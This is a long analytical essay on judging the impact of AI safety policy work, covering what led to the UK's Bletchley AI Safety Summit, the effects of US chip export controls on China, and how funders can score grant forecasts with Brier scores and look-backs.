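On the day the summit was announced, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) later described policymakers that June as "in a state of panic". The order of events is only weak ("straw-in-the-wind") evidence that these claims led to the summit, because several other things had also just happened.

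TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a more detailed account. Two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting in May said that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, and he invited them to the summit.

If the two witnesses remember this correctly, the statement mattered to Sunak personally. But the dates don't fit, since he met the company heads on 24 May and the statement came out six days later. The company heads may have signed it before publication, and Sunak may have heard about it early. The witnesses may also have confused two conversations, since they were recalling a meeting from about 20 months before. Once the statement was famous, they could easily have remembered it as what had been on Sunak's mind all along.

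If Sunak was already inviting people on 24 May to a summit, the Statement on AI Risk can't have given him the idea, because it was published on 30 May. The claim that it did would fail a hoop test. However, the joint statement from 24 May doesn't mention a summit. The eight days between the Statement on AI Risk and the June announcement would have been long enough to decide on one, because the announcement gave no venue and no date beyond "this autumn". Sunak was also about to meet President Biden, and prime ministers like to have something to announce on such trips.

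A researcher could settle this by finding the first Downing Street paper that proposed a summit and checking its date. Until then, a rough calculation may help, starting with a 20% chance that there would have been no summit without the extinction statement. That is generous, because the figure was for an organisation with real access to the decision-makers.

She might think the government had a 90% chance of citing the statement if the claim is true, and a 50% chance if it is false, because the statement was a convenient justification for what ministers already wanted to do. The government had also talked of existential threats and British leadership before the statement came out. She might put the chance of such earlier talk at 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. The two likelihood ratios, 1.8 and 0.5, almost cancel out, and she ends at 18%.

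People in Washington reportedly named the statement overwhelmingly as the catalyst for political interest in AI safety. This is weak evidence that it led to the summit, because they were talking about American politics and the summit was a British decision.

The reviewer also can't learn much from whether the signatories got what they asked for. No government ordered the six-month pause that the first letter called for. The extinction statement called only for the risk to be a global priority, so almost anything a government did about AI safety would have looked like a success.

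### Hogarth's essay

The evidence that Hogarth's essay had a similar effect in Britain is hearsay. The person who asked around in Washington had also heard that it might have, but didn't say who told them.

There is better evidence that the government took Hogarth's essay seriously. It put him in charge of its taskforce two months later, which ministers would hardly have done if they had thought his fears were absurd. But Sunak had already announced the summit by then, so the appointment doesn't show that the essay led to the summit. The essay is also unlikely to have led to the taskforce, because the government announced the £100 million for it less than two weeks after the essay appeared, and agreeing on that much money would normally take longer.

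The essay may still have helped by making fears about AI respectable among the investors and ministers who read the Financial Times. If it did, someone in Downing Street probably circulated it or wrote a note about it in April or May, but no such note is public.

### What else could have produced the summit

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have forced Sunak to think about AI even if nobody had written a letter. But other leaders had seen the same products, so if that were the whole explanation, they should have reacted in much the same way. To some extent they did, as when the G7 agreed in Hiroshima that May to take a shared approach to AI. But Sunak was the one who called a summit on AI safety. Politico, quoted in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, reported that American and European allies saw his plan as an "irritating distraction" from their own efforts.

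The open letters can't be the whole explanation either. French and Japanese ministers could read them too, and they didn't convene an international summit to discuss the risk of extinction. The letters may have been necessary, but something about Britain must also have made a difference.

Sunak's ambitions are the most obvious possible cause of the summit. In its June announcement, the government said that leaving the EU allowed Britain "to act more quickly and agilely". It also celebrated new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic and a European headquarters for the software company Palantir. Sanchez Graells expected Sunak to pitch the UK to Biden as the ideal hub for AI regulation. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill described "a PM with one eye on his legacy". Chris Smyth of The Times, quoted in The Week, thought Sunak had three aims for the summit, only one of which had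 much to do with AI.

The summit very probably would not have happened without Sunak. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, pointed out in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the UK had not bid against other countries for the event, and wrote that the alternative was no summit.

Ambition explains why Britain held a summit, but not why the summit focused on AI's risks. A leader seeking prestige and investment could have celebrated AI instead, and Sunak seems to have preferred that subject. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given a week before the summit, he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that the speech he really wanted to give was about its opportunities. Somebody had convinced him that he should talk about the risks as well. The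 speech also cited warnings from the intelligence services, so they are another possible influence.

He was persuaded that AI was dangerous, but his views on regulation moved much less. In November 2025 he told the journalist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) describes this as a considerable softening, but he had already been reluctant to regulate in March 2023.

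The AI companies also had a motive to influence Sunak. If they had arranged the summit to serve their own interests, we would expect them to have raised the risks first and to have faced few demands afterwards. According to TIME's sources, it was Sunak who raised the risks, which surprised the companies. His government then asked for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and dropped the request when they refused. So officials were not simply doing what the companies wanted, though they soon learned that they had little power over the companies.

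On the other hand, the heads of all three companies had signed the extinction statement, and Hassabis and Amodei praised the summit in the government's press release. The companies are hard to separate from the AI safety community here. Amodei had worried about catastrophic risks for years, but he also ran a business that might gain from rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Anyone who credits the community with the statement has to decide whether to count Amodei's signature as the community's work or the industry's.

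Civil servants and advisers have left less public evidence. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, wrote shortly beforehand that he hoped it would help governments build in-house expertise faster. He added that British leadership on safety was attracting talent and investment. Both may have been his real reasons, but he was promoting an event he had helped organise, and he doesn't say whose idea it was.

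Finally, British organisations close to the AI safety community had been advising officials for years. If they made a difference, government documents from before the letters should show signs of it. In its National AI Strategy of 2021, the government did write that it took the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence seriously. That statement committed it to little, and officials could have picked up the idea from a bestselling book. Still, the British government had already heard about extreme risks when the letters appeared in 2023.

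*Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, from the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), reports that CLTR contributed to and reviewed parts of a 50-page government document on safety practices for AI companies. CLTR's head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, attended the first day of the summit and then took a one-day-a-week secondment to the technology department. These claims would be easy to check with the officials who wrote the document. But they concern what the government published around the summit, and CLTR doesn't claim to have persuaded anyone to hold it.

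The British government publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Counting how often ministers met companies and safety groups between January and June 2023 could help distinguish between these explanations. However, the lists leave out most meetings with civil servants, where a think tank like CLTR would probably do much of its work.

### Would there have been a summit anyway?

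Suppose the letters and the essay had never appeared, and no safety organisation had spent years talking to British officials. Sunak would still have wanted a world role for Britain, and ChatGPT would still have made AI the obvious subject. He might have called a general AI summit, or kept pressing for London to become a centre of regulation without calling one. There is perhaps a 30% chance that Britain would have held no AI summit by the end of 2023. This is a guess, but it should be higher than the 18% chance of no summit without the extinction statement alone, because this scenario removes much more safety work.

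The summit would therefore probably have happened without the community, though the community may well have affected the date. With less alarm in the spring, Sunak might have left Washington without announcing anything and called a meeting in 2024, if he had still been interested.

### Why it was about frontier AI

The agenda is better evidence of the community's influence, because most of the rival explanations don't predict it. Over the summer, the government focused more on "frontier AI", which means the most advanced general-purpose systems. In June it wanted the summit to consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". By 24 August, the wording in the announcement published by Bletchley Park (2023) was "especially at the frontier of development". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes the final scope as precisely defined and limited to the safety of foundation models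 at the research frontier.

Fortune (2023) reported in October that British officials were also pressing other countries to agree to a joint communiqué describing AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed, refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not to existential risk.

A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) described complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". These complaints had some merit, but the summit covered a wider range of topics and views. Of the eight main roundtables on the first day, one dealt with losing control of AI and another with its effects on society, including democracy and human rights. Martin thought existential risk dominated some of the discussions but by no means all, and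 Meta sent senior people to argue for optimism.

The summit's agenda narrowed to frontier AI during the same months in which Hogarth took over the taskforce and researchers at GovAI and elsewhere published proposals for what the summit should do. A wish to give Britain a world role would not by itself explain this focus, because a summit on jobs, schools and hospitals could have done that too. The shock of ChatGPT would not explain it by itself either, because it also raised other concerns, and Sunak himself had talked about jobs and disinformation in May.

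A reviewer might start with a one-in-three chance that, without the AI safety community's work, the summit would have had a much broader agenda or not happened at all. She might then estimate that the summit's narrow focus had an 80% chance of occurring if that claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3.2, which raises her estimate for the claim to 62%.

The main reason for doubt is that the AI companies might have steered the government the same way by themselves. They built the frontier systems, and a meeting about future dangers might have suited them better than one about copyright or their market power. CLTR's staff heard people at events around the summit claim that tech companies had driven the narrow focus to control the debate about regulation. If the companies would have had the same effect without safety work, the 25% might be 50%, which would lower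 the estimate to 44%. Company staff and safety researchers both used the word "frontier", sometimes in papers they had written together, so matching language could have come from either group.

### Who staffed it

People from the AI safety community did work on the summit and the taskforce. Hogarth had publicly shared many of the community's fears before he became chair. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Jade Leung* that Leung took a large pay cut in October 2023 to leave OpenAI and join the government's new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. She had earlier worked at GovAI. The taskforce also partnered with Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people. But it recruited from outside the community too. Rumman Chowdhury, who joined in the same period, is best known for work on bias and other harms that AI already causes.

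In September 2023, Politico reported on the influence of people linked to effective altruism over Sunak's AI plans. But Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, so people who joined the government later that summer can't explain his decision to hold it. When Hogarth arrived later in June, the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI, by his count. Leung started only weeks before the summit, too late to change its agenda much.

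The government had promised to test the most advanced AI models and needed people who knew how. Many of them worked in or near the AI safety community because few others had studied the problem. So the hiring looks more like a result of the government's interest in safety than a cause of it. The hiring may have affected the agenda from June onwards, most likely through Hogarth's appointment.

Years of funding for AI safety research may therefore have mattered mainly by making qualified people available when the government wanted them. This is close to Allan Dafoe's idea in 2020 that most of the value of governance research lies in expertise rather than written answers. To test whether the funding mattered in this way, a researcher would need to know whom Hogarth would have hired without it. If he would have hired equally good people from AI companies or universities, the funding made less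 difference than it appears from the list of names.

### Compared with the chip controls

| | Chip export controls | AI Safety Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Main route of influence | Former CSET staff in the White House | Open letters and an essay, then advice and appointments |
| Were the community's people in place before the decision? | Yes, for well over a year | No senior examples are known |
| Time from publication to decision | 30 months after Khan and Flynn's paper | 11 weeks after the pause letter, 8 days after the extinction statement |
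| Best evidence of influence | Officials' accounts of who pushed the plan through | The focus on frontier AI |
| Strongest rival explanation | America's existing campaign against Chinese technology | ChatGPT and Sunak's wish for a world role |
| Known opposition inside the government | The Treasury and the Commerce Department | None |

The summit came soon after the AI safety work, which makes the case for influence look stronger than it is, because many other events that spring could also have led to it. The chip controls took longer to come about, and there is better evidence of what each party involved wanted.

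Influence is also easier to see when people are known to have opposed a decision. The former CSET staff in Washington had to overcome opposition, but nobody is known to have argued in Downing Street against holding a summit, so researchers have much less evidence of influence there.

The letters were public, so anyone can check their dates and read what the signatories wanted. But hundreds of politicians and journalists also read them, and any of these people might have raised the subject with Sunak. A private briefing is harder to discover, but if a minister spoke to only one outsider and changed her plan the next morning, a reviewer would have far fewer possible influences to consider.

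## Whether the outcome was good, and for how long

A policy win is only an intermediate step in a theory of impact. After the chip controls, the remaining steps were roughly that Chinese laboratories would get fewer good chips and therefore build weaker AI, and that the United States would use its lead to be careful. The last step could easily go wrong, because a country with a lead may speed up to keep it.

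Knowing who caused a policy is little help in judging the value of their work. If there is a 35% chance that CSET brought the controls forward, there is the same chance that it brought forward any harm they do. Suppose a donor thinks the controls are equally likely to do 100 units of good or 50 units of harm. CSET's expected contribution is then 0.35 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) = 8.75 units. If the donor doubled her estimate of the chance that CSET brought the controls forward to 70%, this would rise to 17.5. If she instead kept that estimate at 35% but learned that the controls were good, it would rise to 35, or fall to −17.5 if she learned they were bad.

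### The chip controls, year by year

| Date of the verdict | What a reviewer would have seen | A natural verdict |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A ban on selling the best AI chips to anyone in China | A drastic success |
| October 2023 | Nvidia selling China altered versions of the banned chips, and a new rule to stop it | Leaky, but repaired |
| January 2025 | Two more rounds of restrictions, and a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Strict, but perhaps useless |
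| January 2026 | The Trump administration offering to license better chips than those it had blocked nine months earlier | Half abandoned |
| December 2026 | Nvidia no longer shipping its licensed AI chips to China, and a new rule on renting chips abroad | Tighter again, for now |

After the 2022 export controls banned sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 there instead. These did arithmetic about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data too slowly to be covered by the controls. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them before the Commerce Department restricted both in October 2023. DeepSeek used H800s for the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Its success was better evidence against the 2022 controls than against the stricter ones that replaced them, though many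 people took it to show that the controls in general had failed.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, a chip from the same period, but was good at running trained models. Chinese customers had bought nearly 1.5 million by April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped the sales. The administration agreed to allow sales again that summer, and in December Trump said approved customers could buy the H200 too. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January 2026, under which officials would consider each application instead of presuming refusal, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received.

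By then Beijing was also restricting imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so a reviewer can't credit American policy with every chip missing from Chinese data centres. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports that Beijing had relented. Yet in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

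Chinese companies could still rent the best chips over the internet, mostly from data centres in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is roughly the power of 760 H100s. The Commerce Department now maintains that its October 2023 rule had already made this kind of renting illegal, though that rule never expressly mentioned it, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The official answer to whether the controls had a loophole in 2024 has therefore changed.

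In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before its main obligations took effect, and formally repealed it in November 2026. An advocate who counted the rule as a victory in January would have had to stop counting it four months later.

The law behind the controls has also been used in ways that few people expected. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the government demanded a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government's power to do this comes from export law older than the 2022 rule, but anyone who helped make export controls a normal tool of AI policy may have made such an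 order a little more likely.

Advocates and critics of a policy can usually each find a date when the results seem to support their view. A funder could prevent this by fixing the dates beforehand, perhaps three, five and ten years after the policy, and scoring each period separately. Separate scores would also record early effects that didn't last. For example, later chip sales to Chinese laboratories don't undo the shortage of computing power they had in 2024.

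### Biden's executive order and the summit's legacy

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies that trained the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A reviewer in 2024 who expected the order to last ten years would have overestimated its life about eightfold. A president can issue such an order without a vote in Congress, and his successor can cancel it just as easily. The American institute for testing AI models carried on under a new name, so the order kept some of its value after Trump revoked it.

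The Bletchley summit looked more like the start of a lasting international process on AI safety in May 2024 than it did a year later. At the next summit, in Seoul that month, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused much more on the benefits of AI, and neither Britain nor the United States signed its closing statement.

The summit's main legacy is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which outlasted Rishi Sunak's government. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It provided the secretariat for the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, published in February 2026. Governments had commissioned the first report at Bletchley. This continued work is a good sign that the summit had lasting effects, though it doesn't show that any government or company acted differently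 because of the report.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

ChinaTalk added up China's computing power by source, counting every chip as a number of equivalent H100s:

| Source | H100 equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

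The total of about 2.8 million (ChinaTalk's 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million) is around 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A colleague reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies would need. But he admitted in a second ChinaTalk article that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls worked than China's low share of the world's chips, since China might have bought fewer than the United States anyway. These companies have taken legal risks to smuggle chips and gone to the trouble of renting them in other countries, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get enough at home. Tencent's president said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping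 AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, the controls have serious gaps, but Chinese developers also still want American chips enough to break the rules.

The controls on chipmaking machines have had a clearer effect. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an analyst at the research firm TrendForce told Electronics360 that a near-term breakthrough was unlikely.

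The controls therefore very likely made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. How much this slowed Chinese AI is less certain, since companies can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to become more efficient. But American companies can read about the same techniques and apply them to far more chips, so this argument applies more to China's absolute progress than to its position relative to the United States.

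*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this adaptation by counting how often developers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. For projects related to large language models, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers the researchers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The researchers think the controls may have made open models more attractive in China, because anyone can download and run them without a foreign company's permission.

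Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their evidence for it is weak. They inferred where developers were from the time of day, and assigned all activity up to hour 17 to China. GitHub's records use Universal Time, so this probably includes most of the European working day. One of the four announcements was a law to subsidise American chipmaking. They also report that Chinese research on efficient AI grew relative to American research after 2022, but they compared numbers of papers rather than shares. They would have found the same result if Chinese researchers had published more on every subject.

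### Did they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Before the controls, Chinese chip factories preferred foreign machines and gave Chinese toolmakers little chance to improve theirs. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told The Decoder that this changed with the 2023 restrictions, when the factories had no alternative. Naura registered 779 patents in 2025, more than double its number in 2020 or 2021. An article in American Affairs argues that, without the US controls, factories competing at the cutting edge would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

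CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that China had set out to make its own chip tools long before 2022, and that a state fund invested in AMEC, another toolmaker, in 2015. China also made its greatest progress in parts of the industry that faced no export controls. These are fair objections to the view that controls are the main cause of Chinese progress. They are weaker evidence that controls didn't contribute to it, because governments restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, and progress there would have been slower even without controls.

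Chinese companies' share of the home chip market can rise even as the country gets fewer chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* quotes a projection that Chinese companies would supply 50% of the country's AI chips in 2026. Suppose that China would have used 100 chips without controls, 20 of them Chinese, but uses 60 with controls, 30 of them Chinese. The domestic share is then 50% instead of 20%, but the country has 40% fewer chips.

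Both effects are probably real, but they arrive at different times. The shortage began soon after the rule, while a stronger Chinese industry may take a decade to build. Suppose the controls leave China with 40% less computing power than it would otherwise have had until 2032, and 20% more from then on. The controls will then have given the United States a larger lead if the AI systems that matter most arrive in 2028, but a smaller one if they arrive in 2035. Many people in the AI safety community expect such systems soon, so they have more reason than most to approve of a policy whose drawbacks come late.

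### What the 2022 rule did to the risk of catastrophe

A few days after the rule came out, a contributor to an effective altruism forum wrote a short analysis of it, raising questions about global catastrophic risks that the rule's official defenders and commercial critics weren't discussing much. The analysis is a useful record of what seemed uncertain before anyone knew the results.

The contributor wondered whether the rule would slow Chinese AI for years or for decades, and whether it might eventually produce a powerful, self-sufficient Chinese industry. Evidence since then suggests that the rule has slowed Chinese AI, though it has been partly evaded, and that China's industry has moved somewhat towards self-sufficiency. The contributor also asked whether the controls make war more likely. If the United States and China need each other's goods less, a war would do less economic damage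 to each, which might make one more likely. But if the most dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, the controls might help by postponing that moment.

Four years without a war are almost no evidence that the controls were safe. If the annual chance of a war between the two countries is 1%, the chance of four peaceful years is 96%. If the controls raised the annual chance to 1.5%, the chance of four peaceful years is still 94%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02. Yet an extra half a percentage point a year could outweigh everything else the controls did.

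The last question was whether the controls would make it harder to cooperate on shared dangers such as pandemics. There is some evidence on relations in general. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was also due to expire that month. So the chip dispute does damage relations, but Trump and Xi Jinping still met in Shenzhen two days after the ministry's threat. They pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes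 linger* mentions an earlier agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

The controls evidently haven't made such talks impossible. They may have made the talks less productive, or given China a reason to talk. To find out, a researcher would need to know what Chinese negotiators refused or offered because of the controls, and the negotiators have strong reasons to misrepresent that.

### Did AI safety work speed up the race?

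A more serious charge is that the AI safety community helped start the race it feared. People who warn that machines may soon surpass humans, and that whoever builds them could shape the future, are also telling ambitious people what to build. Some listeners start companies, and others, afraid that those companies will be careless, start rivals that they promise will be safer. Each new competitor leaves the others less time to be careful.

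Commenters debated this in 2026 under Dylan Matthews's essay about how often the AI safety community had been right. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, so he isn't a neutral judge of the people it funds. One commenter suggested that people worried about AI had introduced DeepMind's founders to each other, helped OpenAI get started and made the leaders of AI companies obsessed with the subject, though he admitted he hadn't looked into the history. He thought this was a stronger criticism than the more common complaint that safety work had achieved nothing.

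Parts of this are on the public record. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, which may have influenced what Altman wrote, but Altman was there when OpenAI began. Another commenter mentioned a training method in which people rate a model's answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful and therefore more profitable.

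One reply is that the race would have happened anyway, because chips were getting faster, researchers outside the community were making most of the breakthroughs, and there was a lot of money to be made. A sceptic in the same discussion made a similar argument about the community's achievements. He thought that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models for commercial reasons, and that films such as *The Terminator* had already taught the public to fear AI. If this reasoning is right, the community deserves little blame for the race and little credit for much of what it is proud of. Its defenders can't consistently claim that the benefits depended on the community but the harms would have happened anyway, unless they have separate evidence for each.

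A commenter defended the effective altruism community's early focus on AI by pointing to the fortunes that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away, some of which may go to global health or animal welfare. He thought it plausible that contact with effective altruists had led them to start the company. If so, the community also helped create one of the main competitors in the AI race. Whether this was good depends on how Anthropic affected its rivals' behavior. It may have shamed them into better safety practices, frightened them into releasing models sooner, or both.

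Others replied that the good outweighs the harm. One commenter listed better-staffed government institutes, independent groups that test AI models, and programmes that train safety researchers. A critic objected that these are all intermediate steps, whereas the sceptic had asked whether anyone was safer. The first commenter answered that AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a reasonable argument for judging by intermediate steps, but the final effect is still unknown.

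If there is a 30% chance that the community brought the race forward by two years, the expected loss is 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 months in which the world could have prepared. As a rough estimate, the community did more good than harm only if its other work was worth more than those 7.2 months. This is quite possible, since very few people would have spent that time preparing if nobody had warned of the danger.

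The commenter who made the charge also thought it had little bearing on future safety work, because nobody can now undo the race. He is right that a donor choosing her next grant should ask what the money will do now. But if well-meaning people once made a danger worse by trying to prevent it, she should take more seriously the chance that her grant will do the same.

### Which of these disagreements evidence could settle

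Better records could settle some of these questions. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so a law requiring them to identify their customers would replace ChinaTalk's largest guess with a count. A researcher could test whether the controls helped Chinese toolmakers by comparing a single chip factory's purchases, before and after 2022, of tools that the United States restricted and similar tools that it didn't. Early emails between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic might show whether they would have gone into AI without the safety community, and when.

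Other questions are factual, but we may never have the evidence to answer them. Nobody can observe how likely a war was, or rerun the 2010s without the people who warned about AI. A catastrophe caused by AI would be strong evidence that the race was dangerous, but it might also leave nobody able to evaluate the grants.

People could also agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the controls succeeded. Suppose everyone accepted that the controls gave the United States an extra year's lead and left the overall risk of catastrophe unchanged. Someone who thinks it very important that a democracy leads in AI would call them a success. A donor who cares only about preventing catastrophe would say they achieved nothing. Someone who counts a Chinese patient's interests equally with an American's would also consider the harm from slower medical research in China, and might call them a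 failure.

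## Telling a good bet that failed from a bad bet

If a long-shot grant achieved nothing, the failure alone is weak evidence that the grant was a mistake, so a reviewer has to look at the decision. She can read what the funder wrote before the outcome was known, work out which step in the theory of impact failed, compare the grant with similar bets, and ask people who don't know the result what they think of the original case.

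### A record made before the outcome

The most useful record contains the funder's reasoning, a probability of success, the signs of progress it expected and when, and the conditions under which it would stop. A reviewer can use the reasoning to identify the facts the funder relied on and check whether they were true. She can use the probability to judge how surprising a failure is. A funder can't protect itself by writing 10% every time, because a grant that is less likely to succeed needs a larger potential benefit to justify the same money.

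Dated signs of progress show whether a campaign stalled in its first month or failed at the last step. Stopping conditions matter because most policy grants involve a series of decisions. A foundation may have been right to fund a campaign in January but wrong to renew the grant in June, after the only legislator willing to introduce the bill had dropped out.

The donor adviser Jack Lewars published part of a plan that his firm agreed with a climate advocacy group in 2025. The group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a subsidy for government energy loans, and a 60% chance of keeping tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029. It put 65% on Congress passing a bipartisan permitting bill by the end of its current term. For a bill on industrial carbon emissions, it gave 20% for the House and 30% for the Senate. Lewars finds that fundraisers like to promise impressive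 milestones, but when he asks for percentages, their colleagues who run the programmes often think those milestones are unlikely. If a group offers a target it is 95% sure of reaching, he checks whether the target is worth having.

Even this plan has gaps. A donor can't work out from the two figures for the emissions bill how likely it is to pass both chambers. The chance could be anything up to 20%, and would be 6% if the two votes were independent. If the permits bill fails, the group's fallback is to have "groundwork laid" for the next Congress, which it gives a 75% chance provided the Democrats control the House. Writing down a fallback stops people from inventing one later, but nobody can score this one until the group defines groundwork, perhaps as a named sponsor and a committee hearing.

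Even careful funders can fail to specify fully in advance how they will judge a grant. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell gave about $13 million to a nonprofit that helped Tanzania's government supply clinics with amoxicillin tablets for children with pneumonia. The work resembles AI policy work more than most of GiveWell's grants do, because much of it was advice to officials, who might have improved the supply anyway. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that the share of clinics with the drug in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. GiveWell also tracked other medicines to estimate what would have happened without the grant, but it hadn't decided beforehand which one to use for comparison.

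The choice of comparison changes whether the grant looks successful. From May 2020 to March 2022, the availability of amoxicillin rose by 10 percentage points. Over the same period, the availability of zinc and rehydration salt packs fell by 10 points, while that of iron and folic acid pills rose by 14. The grant looks like a clear success compared with the zinc and rehydration salts, but a slight failure compared with the pills. GiveWell calls its omission a mistake and acknowledges that the comparison its grantee considers suitable is also the one that makes the grant look best.

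### What five forecasts can tell a donor

A donor can score a plan like the climate group's with the *Brier score*. She squares the gap between each forecast's stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The results in this table are invented.

| Target | Stated probability | Invented result | Squared gap |
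|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the loan subsidy | 25% | Failed | 0.0625 |
| Keep the tax credits | 60% | Succeeded | 0.1600 |
| Emissions bill passes the House | 20% | Failed | 0.0400 |
| Emissions bill passes the Senate | 30% | Failed | 0.0900 |
| Permits bill passes | 65% | Succeeded | 0.1225 |

The squares add up to 0.475, so the Brier score is 0.475/5 = 0.095, which looks excellent mostly because of luck. If the group's probabilities were exactly right, its expected score would be 0.205, and ordinary luck would move the score by about 0.08 in either direction. If the permits bill had failed, the score would have been 0.155.

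The score is also nearly useless for catching exaggeration. Suppose the group had doubled all its chances to impress donors, and the true figures were 12.5%, 30%, 10%, 15% and 32.5%. Its expected score would be 0.200, slightly better than if its stated chances had been accurate. Exaggeration makes the forecasts worse, but unlikely bets are easier to score well on because they usually fail, and here the two effects roughly cancel out.

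The donor learns more by comparing how probable the results were if the group's stated chances were accurate and if they were double the true chances. The two successes and three failures in the table are 2.5 times as probable if the stated chances were accurate. If the permits bill had failed too, the results would be 1.5 times as probable if the stated chances were doubled. So if she started with even odds between the two explanations, she would end up 72% confident in the group's figures with that one bill passed, but only 39% confident if it had failed. Even if the stated chances were accurate, the group would have had a 6% chance of missing all five targets.

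She would need about 30 independent forecasts like these to catch this kind of doubling reliably. One group making five a year would take six years to produce them, though a funder with six such grantees could collect them in one year. The climate group's five forecasts provide less evidence than five independent ones would, because the same Congress decides most of the outcomes.

Several forecasts can easily amount to one if they all depend on the same event. GiveWell made three forecasts about its 2019 grant in Tanzania, at 40%, 35% and 5%, and none of the events happened. The first was that the programme would become one of GiveWell's top charities. The other two each required that and something more, so they had to fail once the first did. None of the three was about whether clinics would have the drug. GiveWell still thinks it would make the grants again.

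### Which step failed, and who could have known

A reviewer who knows which step failed can ask whether anyone should have seen that it was weak. GiveWell has asked this in some of its "look-backs", the reviews of past grants that it began publishing in 2025. Adam Salisbury, who led several of them, compares two delays in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion. Covid-19 disrupted the work in Tanzania, and he thinks that would have been hard to predict. A presidential election delayed the rollout of a malaria vaccine in Kenya, and GiveWell should have anticipated that. Neither delay was the grantee's fault, but only the one in Kenya counts against GiveWell's planning.

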